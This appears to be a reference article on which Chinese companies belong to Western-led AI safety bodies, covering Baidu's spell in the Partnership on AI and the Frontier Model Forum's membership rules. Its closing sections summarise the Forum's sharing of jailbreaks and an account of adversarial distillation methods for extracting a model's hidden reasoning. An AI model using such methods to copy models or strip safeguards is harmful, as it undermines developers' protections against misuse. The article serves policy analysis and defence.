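# Chinese AI Firms in Western-Led Industry Safety Bodies

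## What counts as an industry safety body, a member and a Chinese firm

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and companies whose platforms carry AI-generated content, have set up joint organisations to limit the harm their products do. Competing firms use these organisations to discuss risks, warn one another about attacks, agree on tests and write common standards. American companies founded most of them. Chinese companies have joined several, usually in small numbers, but as of June 2026 none belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading American AI developers exchange confidential warnings about their models. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, belonged to the Partnership on AI from 2018 to 2020. TikTok, the video app that Beijing-based ByteDance created, joined the steering committee of a media-labelling coalition in July 2026. How much the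 two cases have in common depends on what kind of body each company joined, on what terms it joined, and on whether TikTok is a Chinese company.

An industry safety body is a standing organisation, run or funded mainly by companies, that works to reduce harm from their products. This definition excludes summits, open letters and government institutes. A body is Western-led if companies based in North America or Europe founded it and mostly govern it. It has mixed membership if Western and Chinese companies both belong to it with comparable rights. The definition of mixed membership includes rights because several bodies admit companies on very unequal terms.

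### What the members share

The Partnership on AI is mainly a forum for exchanging opinions. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) describes it as a non-profit consortium, founded in 2016, in which companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss responsible AI and produce shared guidance. According to Partnership on AI's *Our Partners*, its 142 partners attend meetings, sit on steering committees, help to develop recommendations and test them in their own organisations. None of these activities requires a partner to reveal secrets. The Partnership fits the definition of an industry body only loosely. Large American technology companies founded it and help to fund it, but more than half of the partners on an older Partnership on AI list were non-profits.

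The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, handles far more delicate material. Its subject is frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and above all the risk that such models help someone to make a biological or chemical weapon or to mount a serious cyberattack. In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to exchange confidential information, whose scope Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

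- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning who is trying to steal or tamper with models, and by what route;
- capabilities of concern, such as signs that a model could help with weapons or operate without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with one another, while protecting intellectual property and checking compliance with competition law. A jailbreak that still works is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so every member has a reason to care who else receives it.

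Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, also share information that they keep from the public, but this information reveals much less. Their main tool is hash-sharing. A company that finds a terrorist video computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and adds it to a common database with labels for the type of content and any terrorist group involved. Other members compare material on their own platforms with the database, which lets them find copies without receiving the video. GIFCT explains that members share no user data and that each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, including about 123,500 that members added that year.

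The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which began work in 2021, produces a technical standard for Content Credentials, signed metadata that records the origin and edits of a piece of media. Viewers can use it to tell, for instance, that a picture came from an image generator. Members debate drafts in working groups, but the finished specification is open to everyone.

Two more organisations, MLCommons and the PyTorch Foundation, are only partly about safety. MLCommons, a consortium that took its present form in 2020, is best known for MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It also has a working group on AI risk and reliability, which develops AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. The PyTorch Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in 2022, looks after source code, chiefly PyTorch,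 a software library that developers use to build and train models. Safety is a minor part of its work. One of its projects, Safetensors, is a file format that keeps a downloaded model from running hidden code when a user opens it. Chinese companies have been more visible in these two organisations than in the others, which makes both useful for comparison. A seat in either is good evidence that rivals can share a test or a code base, but rather weak evidence that they would share a list of unrepaired weaknesses.

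### Members, signatories and contributors

A report that a Chinese company has "joined" a safety effort can refer to different commitments. A member is a company that a body has formally admitted, with the dues, votes and access set by that body's rules. A signatory has signed a pledge without joining a standing organisation. A contributor supplies code, data or test results, whether or not it is a member.

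Firms can contribute code to the PyTorch Foundation's projects without being members, but they need a paid membership to get a vote. More than 250 organisations across China contribute to the foundation's projects, according to Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). A platinum member pays $350,000 a year, according to the PyTorch Foundation's price list, and gets one voting seat on the governing board and another on the technical advisory council. Gold members pay $150,000 and get one board seat for every three gold members. Before Alibaba Cloud became a platinum member in September 2026, its engineers could improve PyTorch, but the company had no say over the foundation's budget or direction.

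Zhipu AI, a Beijing model developer, is a clear example of a signatory. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Signing committed it to publishing a safety framework, but did not make it a member of any body or give it access to the information that Frontier Model Forum members share with one another. A company may also sign a pledge as part of joining an organisation. *Announcing Tech Against Terrorism's Newest Member* (Southey, 2022) reports that TikTok signed the Tech Against Terrorism Pledge when it joined that group, which mentors platforms on terrorist content. GIFCT is a separate body, which TikTok did not join until 2025. GIFCT members get access to the hash database. In return, according to GIFCT's *Membership*, they must pay annual dues, publish regular transparency reports, maintain a working appeals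 process for users and publicly commit to the United Nations principles on business and human rights.

Members of a safety body do not always have an equal say in running it. GIFCT's *Governance* states that Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold board seats as founders, and that the members elect up to two more companies each year. TikTok can therefore vote on at most two of five seats. Members have a much more equal say in the Frontier Model Forum, where each of the six companies has one board member, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

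C2PA has three levels of membership, and its name for the lowest, "contributor", can mislead. C2PA (2025) lists contributor membership as free and open to anyone. General members apply and pay $5,000, while steering members are invited and pay $27,000. Under the C2PA charter, contributors have no place on the steering committee and no part in decisions that need a supermajority. The November 2026 list in C2PA's *Membership* has TikTok on the steering committee, where it helps to run the project with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Huawei and the phone maker vivo are general members, and small firms such as Shenzhen Guoshi Certification are contributors, so they belong to C2PA but do not help to run it.

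At MLCommons, two companies with the same membership rank can have different rights. In 2025 a large company paid $90,000 a year, plus another $90,000 on joining, for voting rights and access to every working group. MLCommons' *Get Involved* makes an exception for companies under certain American trade restrictions, which may become members but may take part only in "Open Initiatives". Under the test of comparable rights, such a company does not make the membership mixed. The risk and reliability group has no entry requirement, so a company can work on the safety benchmark without joining MLCommons.

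### Which companies are Chinese

A Chinese firm is a company with its headquarters in mainland China, or one that such a company controls. The definition does not use place of registration, because the parent companies of Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance are all registered in the Cayman Islands. It also excludes universities and research centres. For example, the Partnership on AI listed the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing among its academic partners in 2021, but the centre does not count as a firm because it sells no AI products and has no models to protect.

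TikTok is the hardest case to classify. Until early 2026 it was clearly a Chinese firm, because ByteDance owned the whole business, wherever TikTok's offices were. A 2024 American law barred TikTok from operating in the United States under that ownership, and the US business passed to a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture. *The TikTok saga* (Sifaoui, 2026) reports that ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the new company and that non-Chinese investors hold the rest, including 15 percent each for the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX. It also reports that ByteDance kept the shopping service, the advertising business and the intellectual property in the recommendation algorithm.

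By shareholding, then, the joint venture is not a Chinese firm, but TikTok in the rest of the world still is. GIFCT admitted TikTok in 2025, before the split, so its member was clearly the Chinese firm when it joined. C2PA's steering committee includes "TikTok Inc.", which is not the joint venture's name, and the executive who spoke for the company when C2PA (2026) announced the appointment works on its global public policy team. Both details suggest that C2PA's member is the part ByteDance still owns, though this is an inference from a name and a job title. TikTok is best treated as an unusual Chinese firm, because it has offices, staff and regulators in the West. A body willing to admit it might well hesitate over a company run entirely from Beijing or Hangzhou.

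Classifying firms by who controls them makes other cases easier. A cloud company that Alibaba sets up in Singapore to serve foreign customers is a Chinese firm, because Alibaba controls it from Hangzhou. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing is not, even if most of its scientists are Chinese citizens, and its work in a safety body would count as Microsoft's. Lenovo, the computer maker, is harder to classify because it has head offices in both Beijing and North Carolina, and its largest shareholder is a Beijing holding company. It fits the definition, but its presence in a Western-led body is weaker evidence than Baidu's would be.

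### The Entity List and published information

American export law restricts dealings with companies largely according to lists, rather than according to whether they are Chinese. The most important list here is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports of controlled goods, software and technology need a US government licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019, but most Chinese companies are not. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge, states in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016) that American companies may deal with a listed organisation, but that it regards every such transaction as a warning sign and most commonly presumes it will refuse a licence. A listed company may therefore sit in a meeting, but giving its employee controlled source code or technology there can count as an export, even inside the United States. The general way round this is to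 publish the material. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, unclassified technology and software count as "published", and so fall outside the regulations, once the public can obtain them and pass them on without restriction. OIF, an industry forum for optical networking, cites this section in its statement on listed companies.

This rule favours bodies that publish their work. Huawei is a member of both C2PA and the PyTorch Foundation, and the distinction MLCommons makes between its open projects and its other work follows the same logic. The Frontier Model Forum could not use the rule for its confidential exchanges, because publishing a jailbreak would defeat the purpose of sharing it confidentially. Bodies whose work leads to a public product can also face restrictions. SPEC, which writes computer benchmarks, reports that it still could not readmit former members on the list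 when the US government eased its rules for standards work in 2020 (SPEC, 2025).

The law also treats subsidiaries differently than the control test does. The Bureau of Industry and Security has long applied a listing to a company's branches but not automatically to its separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which would cover a listed group's overseas cloud arm (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It suspended the change that November. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*, the wider rule was to return on 10 November 2026 unless the government extended the suspension.

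### The six bodies in late 2026

Chinese membership is hardest to establish at MLCommons. eeNews Europe's *Open engineering consortium for machine learning formed from MLPerf* lists Alibaba, Baidu and the server maker Inspur among the founders. According to Policy Risk's *MLCommons AI Group Expands with Global Companies and Experts*, an automated summary of a government notice, Huawei joined in late 2024. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* lists 24 organisations that submitted results to a 2026 round of tests, of which Lenovo is the only Chinese firm. The Frontier Model Forum's six members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's congressional testimony (Meserole, 2026).

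| Body | Members share | Founded | Chinese companies as members, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Opinions and guidance | 2016 | None known since Baidu left in 2020 |
| GIFCT | Fingerprints of terrorist content | 2017 | TikTok |
| MLCommons | Measurements | 2020 | Probably Huawei and Lenovo; the founders' current status is unclear |
| C2PA | A technical standard | 2021 | TikTok (steering), Huawei and vivo (general), some small firms (contributor level) |
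| PyTorch Foundation | Source code | 2022 | Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon, Huawei |
| Frontier Model Forum | Confidential risk information | 2023 | None as of June |

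## Baidu in the Partnership on AI, 2018 to 2020

Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in October 2018 and had left by June 2020. It was the first Chinese company to join, and the partner lists that the Partnership published in February 2021 and March 2026 include no Chinese companies. The Partnership's director attributed the exit to Baidu's finances, while some commentators thought worsening relations between the United States and China mattered more. The evidence does not settle the question, but it fits the financial explanation better than those commentators allowed. It also suggests that Baidu had little to lose by leaving.

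### The Partnership when Baidu joined

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership in September 2016, and Apple joined the following January. According to WARC, a marketing research service, it had 70 members by October 2018, including universities and two United Nations agencies, Unicef and the UN Development Programme. The Partnership later acknowledged that the six companies had initially supported it through multi-year grants.

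The Partnership's founders had planned for equal numbers of directors from companies and from elsewhere. The 2017 directors named in its tax filings, which ProPublica collects under the title *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, fit that plan. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired the board, and Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, a charity, was vice chair. Other directors came from the American Civil Liberties Union and from universities.

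Under the rules in the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the board must approve every application, and each for-profit partner makes an annual charitable contribution. Board members do not decide what individual projects conclude, a rule intended to keep the founding companies from suppressing recommendations that might hurt their profits.

Most of the work took place in working groups, of which there were three in October 2018: labour and the economy; safety-critical AI; and fair, transparent and accountable AI. The groups brought together staff from partner organisations to work on research and recommendations. Partners also agreed to uphold the Partnership's tenets, a set of general principles on matters such as privacy, security and accountability to the public. The Partnership had no power to enforce the tenets or the recommendations.

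Baidu risked little as a member of the Partnership on AI, since it did not have to reveal secrets and could leave when it liked. Secrecy therefore cannot explain much about Baidu's time in the Partnership, though it is an obvious obstacle to Chinese membership of a body like the Frontier Model Forum.

### What each side said in October 2018

The Partnership on AI (2018) announced Baidu's admission on 16 October, in English and Chinese. It called this "the beginning of PAI's entrance into China" and promised to continue adding Chinese companies and civil society groups as members. Terah Lyons, its executive director, argued that a discussion of AI's future was incomplete without China because so much AI work was happening there.

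Ya-Qin Zhang, then Baidu's president, said that the company looked forward to "both sharing our own insights and learning from our international peers". He added that developers should consider safety, fairness and transparency from the start of every project. As evidence of Baidu's interest in safety, the announcement cited a report on self-driving cars it had published that July. The announcement also said that Baidu's "AI leaders" would join the working groups, but did not name them.

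Baidu was the first Chinese company to join the Partnership, but arguably not its first Chinese member. WARC pointed out that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, whose Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research is an academic partner, had joined earlier.

Arab News' *Search engine Baidu becomes first China firm to join US AI ethics* (2018) reported that a Chinese ministry had named Baidu one of four national AI champions the year before. US officials were discussing stricter security reviews of AI and other advanced technology, partly because China's plan for the industry encouraged companies to share technology with military researchers. Companies from the two countries were still building closer ties. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all opened AI laboratories in China in the previous year and attended a government AI forum there in September, while Baidu and other Chinese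 firms had opened laboratories in the United States.

Nothing suggests that the Chinese government objected. *Baidu becomes first Chinese member of US-led AI alliance*, an article in the state-owned China Daily, mostly repeated the Partnership's announcement and quoted Lyons and Zhang approvingly. As a national champion, Baidu would probably not have joined an American-led group against the government's wishes, although no public document shows that officials approved the decision.

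### What Baidu did as a member

There is almost no public evidence of what Baidu did in the Partnership. The Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) covers the only full calendar year of Baidu's membership, and the company appears there once, in the list of partners. Sony, the BBC and the trade union federation UNI Global commented on their experience of the Partnership in the report, but Baidu did not. Neither the report nor the 2018 announcement names a Baidu employee in a working group or credits the company with any part of a publication.

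Baidu appears only in the list, but this is weak evidence that it was inactive. Most of the other 22 companies also appear only there, and working groups did much of their business in private. Individual papers may acknowledge Baidu's staff. The tax filings for 2018, 2019 and 2020 are stronger evidence that Baidu had no part in running the organisation, since they list no director from the company. Several of its American competitors had board seats throughout.

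The Partnership's programme in 2019 focused heavily on the United States, and parts of it were of little direct use to Baidu, a Chinese search company. Its best-known report that year criticised the software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It also took partners to Montgomery, Alabama, to visit a museum and memorial on slavery and mass incarceration, as background to its work on fairness.

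Other projects were closer to Baidu's business. The Partnership was developing a standard way to document machine-learning systems and helping to shape a competition to detect deepfakes. It was also urging governments to make it easier for AI researchers to get visas. Baidu had an obvious interest in this, because Chinese researchers often had difficulty with American visas. The Partnership held 25 workshops in 2019, and named Beijing among more than a dozen places where it had gathered members of its community. It did not explain what the Beijing gathering was for or whether Baidu took part.

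### The exit

On 18 June 2020, the magazine Wired broke the news that Baidu had left, in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Knight, 2020). The article quoted Baidu as saying that it "shares the vision of the Partnership on AI", that it was "in discussions about renewing our membership" and that it remained open to working with other companies on AI. Lyons, speaking for the Partnership, said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to resume its membership in 2021.

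The two statements are compatible, but Baidu's, as quoted by Wired, contains no reason for leaving. The financial explanation therefore rests on Lyons's account of what the company had told the Partnership. Lyons had some reason to prefer that explanation, because the Partnership had promised to recruit more Chinese members and a budget problem at Baidu would be less embarrassing than a political one.

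The exact date of Baidu's exit is unclear. The annual report, whose opening letter is dated 30 January 2020, still listed Baidu as a partner, so it probably left between then and mid-June. For-profit partners contribute annually and Baidu spoke of "renewing", so it most likely did not make a yearly payment when it came due. That would be a quieter decision than resigning in protest, and easier to reverse.

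### What membership cost

The Partnership declined to tell Wired what Baidu had paid. Knight therefore estimated the dues from the annual report, which projected revenue of $8.14 million for 2019 and listed 23 for-profit members. If those companies had supplied all of the revenue, the average would have been:

$8.14 million ÷ 23 ≈ $354,000

This is an upper limit on the average, because charitable foundations supplied some of the money. Knight concluded that each company paid in the "low to mid six figures". A payment of $350,000 would be about 0.002 percent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion.

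Later filings show that the Partnership's 2019 revenue was $6.14 million, about $2 million less than it had projected, according to ProPublica. That lowers the maximum to an average of about $267,000 for each of the 23 companies.

An average may also be a poor guide to what any one company paid. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers 2020, lists 14 large contributors without their names. Seven of them gave exactly $400,000, and the largest gave $1.1 million. Together the 14 gave about $7.05 million of the Partnership's $7.29 million in contributions, leaving about $244,000 from everyone else. Some partners must therefore have paid far less than the average, or nothing that year. The repeated $400,000 looks like a standard rate for large companies. If it was, Baidu's fee was probably about the same, but this is a guess, since some of the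 14 may have been foundations and Baidu may have negotiated its own terms.

Baidu could afford the fee on any of these figures, but it may still have left because it thought membership wasn't worth the money. Companies rarely compare a membership fee with their total revenue. A department pays it from its own budget, and when managers order cuts, a subscription with no clear return is easy to give up. Baidu's profits had fallen steeply in 2019, and in the months when Baidu left, the pandemic was reducing spending on advertising, its main source of income.

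### Explanations for the exit

The best evidence for the financial explanation is that other companies left at around the same time. Seven of the 23 for-profit members on the January 2020 list are missing from the list that the Partnership on AI published in February 2021: Baidu, Cogitai, Element AI, Ernst & Young, Health Catalyst, PayPal and Salesforce. Larger companies bought Cogitai and Element AI, both start-ups, at around this time, so their absence means little. The other four are established Western companies, about a fifth of the remaining for-profit members, and they left within roughly a year of Baidu for reasons that can have had little to do with China. Their departures make Baidu's exit look much less exceptional, but press coverage in June 2020 could not take them into account because the later list did not yet exist.

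A temporary shortage of money may explain why Baidu left in 2020, but it does not explain why the company stayed away. Baidu had hoped to return in 2021, and its revenue grew again that year, yet there is no sign that it rejoined. The Partnership probably still wanted large contributors, since ProPublica's figures show that its spending exceeded its revenue in every year from 2019 to 2023, by about $2.5 million in 2021.

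Many observers at the time thought the reasons were political instead. In October 2019 the US government had added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included leading Chinese AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. Paul Triolo, an analyst of technology and geopolitics at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Wired that after Baidu joined, "the whole issue of China and AI became a hot potato". *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a summary of the Wired report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that experts believed the exit had more to do with these tensions than with money, but does not name them.

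Triolo's remark better explains why other Chinese companies did not follow Baidu into the Partnership than why Baidu left. The October 2019 listing did not include Baidu, and Knight noted that the restrictions had not affected the company. Even a listed company could have taken part in much of the Partnership's work, since export controls do not apply to published material. Baidu was also still willing to work with American-led organisations, and helped to found MLCommons later in 2020. The Partnership was still willing to admit institutions from Beijing. The Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy seems to have joined in the same year that Baidu left, since it is on the February 2021 list but not the January 2020 one.

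These facts do not rule out political pressure. A research centre linked to an American think tank is in a different position from a national champion such as Baidu, and MLCommons gave Baidu a more tangible benefit, a say in the tests customers use to compare AI hardware. If Baidu's managers feared criticism at home or suspicion in Washington, an ethics forum that included human rights groups was the sort of body they would leave first. But no public statement from Baidu, the Partnership or either government shows that such fears influenced the decision.

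Baidu may simply have gained too little from membership. The Partnership published its main recommendations, so a company could read and apply them without paying. Partners also got influence over the drafts, contact with one another and a better reputation. That reputation was useful to an American company facing questions from Congress, journalists and its own employees. But Baidu earned most of its money in China, where few users or regulators would have known or cared whether it belonged. This would explain both why Baidu left and why it didn't return, and it is compatible with what Lyons said, because a fee seems too high when the benefit is small.

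Being the only Chinese member could have further reduced the benefit to Baidu. The Partnership had told Baidu and the public to expect more Chinese members, but Knight found that no other Chinese company had joined by the time Baidu left. With two or three others present, Baidu's staff might have been able to put Chinese concerns on the agenda, and membership would have looked more normal in China. Alone, Baidu risked having to speak for the whole country. This explanation is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. The Partnership does not publish the applications its board receives, so it is unclear whether it failed to attract other Chinese companies or turned some away.

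Internal records could distinguish between the four explanations, because each implies something different about what Baidu and the Partnership were doing in the months before Baidu left.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cost | Baidu cut other memberships at the same time, including Chinese ones, or asked the Partnership for lower dues |
| US–China relations | Baidu's lawyers, or officials in either country, advised against renewal |
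| Little benefit | Baidu's staff had stopped attending working groups well before the payment came due |
| Isolation | Baidu pressed the Partnership to recruit other Chinese companies and complained when none joined |

Until such records appear, the most reasonable reading is that Baidu got little from membership and gave it up in a year when it was looking for savings. Politics probably mattered more afterwards, by discouraging Baidu from returning and other Chinese companies from applying. The October 2019 listing also reduced the number of likely candidates. It included iFlytek, another of the four national champions.

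### Chinese membership since 2020

The Partnership has grown since Baidu left, from 98 partners at the end of 2020 to 142 now. Only 17 of the 98 came from industry. The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the current partners, along with banks, foundations, news organisations and universities. Companies supplied 53 percent of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47 percent.

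Neither Baidu nor any other Chinese AI developer is on that list. TikTok is not on it either, although it supports the Partnership's framework for responsible use of synthetic media, which is open to non-partners. Corporate membership has also declined among Asian companies outside China. Samsung, SoftBank and Sony all belonged alongside Baidu in 2019, and only Sony remains.

Four partners on the list have Chinese connections. The Hong Kong university's AI centre and the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center remain, as does the Digital Asia Hub, a research group that began in Hong Kong and has been a partner since at least 2019. The newest is Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. It researches AI safety, advises AI companies and policymakers, and organises meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. The Partnership on AI announced its admission along with that of nine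 other organisations, and listed China among the countries where the new partners were headquartered.

Concordia AI is the closest the Partnership has come to replacing Baidu, but it does not develop frontier models, so it cannot change how a Chinese model is built by adopting a recommendation itself. It can pass ideas between the Partnership and the Chinese companies it advises. Its founder, Brian Tse, had previously been a senior adviser to the Partnership, according to *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI.

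More recently, the Partnership on AI announced five new partners, including MLCommons and the law firm DLA Piper, none of them Chinese. It has therefore kept only half of its 2018 promise to bring in both companies and civil society groups from China. Chinese research and advisory organisations have joined and stayed, but Baidu remains the only Chinese company known to have been a partner.

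## The Frontier Model Forum: its members, entry criteria and confidential exchanges

No Chinese company has ever belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. All six members are American, and three have reportedly used it to exchange information about Chinese rivals they accuse of copying their models. The published entry criteria do not mention nationality, but competitors would probably judge a Chinese company's application, and some of the information members share in confidence concerns attacks they attribute to Chinese companies. Baidu faced neither difficulty at the Partnership on AI.

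### Origins, governance and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The week before, President Biden had met seven AI companies, including the four founders, to seek voluntary safeguards, as AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023) noted. In its founding announcement, the Forum offered to support the AI work of the G7, the OECD and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, none of which includes China.

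The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and other business leagues. According to its *Our mission*, it does not lobby, and members' fees fund its work. An operating board of members' representatives oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. Of the six directors named in the Forum's December 2025 annual report, four worked on policy or public affairs, including OpenAI's head of national security policy. The board has no outside directors, whereas the Partnership on AI planned to give half its board seats to people from outside industry.

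The Frontier Model Forum's founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". An earlier version of the Forum's governance page still included plans for a global advisory board of leaders from across the field, but the current version does not mention one. Such a board could have given a Chinese researcher some influence over the Forum's priorities without access to its confidential material.

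Membership appears to be expensive. The annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If the six members had paid equal shares in 2025, each would have paid:

$3 million ÷ 6 = $500,000

That is somewhat more than the $400,000 that large companies seem to have paid the Partnership on AI in 2020. The Forum's membership page doesn't list fees, so some members may pay much more than others.

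### Six American members

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, and the membership seems to have stayed the same through late 2026. The six names on the Forum's undated membership page match those Meserole gave Congress in June 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to the end of July 2026, records no other admission. Every member except Meta provided a statement for a Forum announcement in November, but nothing suggests that Meta has left.

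European developers are also absent from the Forum, including Mistral AI, the leading French developer. xAI, the American company that makes the Grok models, is not a member either. Mistral and xAI both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, as Zhipu did, so they had accepted at least some of the obligations the Forum expects of its members.

European developers such as Mistral are also absent from the Forum, which makes the lack of Chinese members weaker evidence of a policy of excluding Chinese companies. Developers may stay out because they do not want to pay, prefer not to share information with larger rivals, or do not meet the criteria. But the absence of European companies does not show that a Chinese company would be welcome, because a developer in Beijing would raise questions about export controls and espionage, most of which would not apply to Mistral. The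 Forum has not published a list of applicants, so it is unclear whether any Chinese or European company has applied and been rejected.

### What an applicant must show

When the Forum began, its conditions were brief. Campus Technology (2023) reported that it wanted organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, were dedicated to safety, and were willing to join in common projects and share information. The Frontier Model Forum's current membership page is more demanding, and sets six requirements:

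1. **Capability.** The company must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
2. **Acknowledgement of risk.** It must state publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society.
3. **Published guidelines.** It must disclose how it evaluates and reduces those risks.
4. **Safety reviews.** It must show that it assesses models throughout their life, and that an assessment can delay or suspend a release.
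5. **Outside research.** It must show that it supports AI safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
6. **Participation and money.** It must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

The Forum's capability requirement uses a generous definition of a frontier model. The model must outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged by ordinary benchmarks or by tests of dangerous capabilities. In December 2026, for example, a company would meet this requirement with a model better than any in wide use since December 2025, even if several newer models were ahead of it. The Forum says it chose this definition to include more companies that could contribute. The definition would not exclude every Chinese developer, since Moonshot AI's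 Kimi K3 came close to the best public models on its release in July 2026, according to company benchmarks reported by Fortune (2026).

Two of the requirements call for public statements, so anyone can check whether a company has met them. The others depend on evidence or promises that an applicant gives the Forum, and the membership page does not specify how much evidence is enough. If a company has a rule that lets its safety team stop a release but has never used it, for instance, whoever assesses the application must judge whether the rule is sufficient.

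The Forum has not said publicly who decides on membership applications. Its membership page provides only an email address for enquiries. The operating board most likely decides, since it oversees the organisation, but the Forum's public pages do not confirm this or explain whether one member could block an applicant. If the board does decide, Chinese developers would need the consent of companies they compete with. The Forum has no rule on nationality, but that would offer them little protection, because directors could turn down an application on other grounds.

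### How the confidential exchange works

The Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, after about a year of work with members' lawyers and technical staff. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had already helped to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI released reports on malicious users. The agreement extended this sharing to unpublished material.

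Sharing is voluntary, but the material must be about vulnerabilities, threats or capabilities of concern. Reports of vulnerabilities and threats mainly help the other companies defend themselves. Those companies also learn something about a competitor's progress when it reports that its model can carry out part of a cyberattack without human help.

Recipients may use the material only for safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine: detecting threats, training models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, conducting safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. A member that receives a collection of jailbreaks may use it to generate examples that train its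 own model to refuse them, but it may not use a rival's account of a dangerous capability to build a more powerful product.

Other members would find it hard to detect a breach of these limits, because the recipient would mostly use the material inside its laboratories. The Forum acknowledges in the same brief that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear legal liability, penalties from regulators or a loss of competitive advantage. American rivals have some reason to fear all three, but they can sue one another in the same courts.

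The law is another source of uncertainty. Chris Meserole told Congress that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allows (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Six American companies already want that guidance for exchanges among themselves. If a Chinese company joined, members would have to consider export controls almost every time someone disclosed unpublished technical details.

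The agreement is formally separate from membership, and Meserole describes it as a "side agreement" that all members have signed. In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing information with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers. It did not name any. A company could therefore take part in some exchanges without a board seat, and the Forum could in principle offer a Chinese developer a narrow arrangement, such as one limited to jailbreaks. But the Forum also hopes to share more with governments, and many frontier developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, so a Chinese company might reasonably worry about where its disclosures would end up.

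There is little public evidence of how well the exchange works. According to the February update, members have exchanged jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and the Forum has used shared material to write guidance and build test datasets on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. By May the Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no examples. GIFCT, another closed exchange, publishes the number of hashes its members add each year. The Forum's reports include no comparable figures, such as how many jailbreaks members shared or how quickly recipients fixed them. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but a simple count would be unlikely to help an attacker.

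### The dispute over distillation

In 2026 the members became much more explicit about their concern over Chinese developers. It centred on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when a developer breaches another company's terms to obtain its models' outputs.

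The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation*, published on 23 February 2026, explains the main methods of copying a model. Many target the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Developers usually hide most of this reasoning from users, but a copier can try to recover it by asking for detailed solutions to difficult problems, by submitting draft reasoning for the model to correct, or by having the model grade answers and explain its marking. Another method uses a program called a discriminator, which learns to tell the copy's answers from the original's. The copier then adjusts the copy until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. The Forum concedes that all these methods also have innocent uses, which makes copying hard to detect.

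The Forum argues that distillation is a safety problem because the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A model might learn to write sophisticated code, for example, without learning to refuse requests for malicious software. This is plausible, but the brief contains no experiment that measures how much safety training the student loses, and the student's developer could add its own safeguards. The Forum also applies the term "malicious actors" to everyone who distils without permission, including both a business that wants a cheaper chatbot and a group planning a cyberattack, although the two present quite different dangers.

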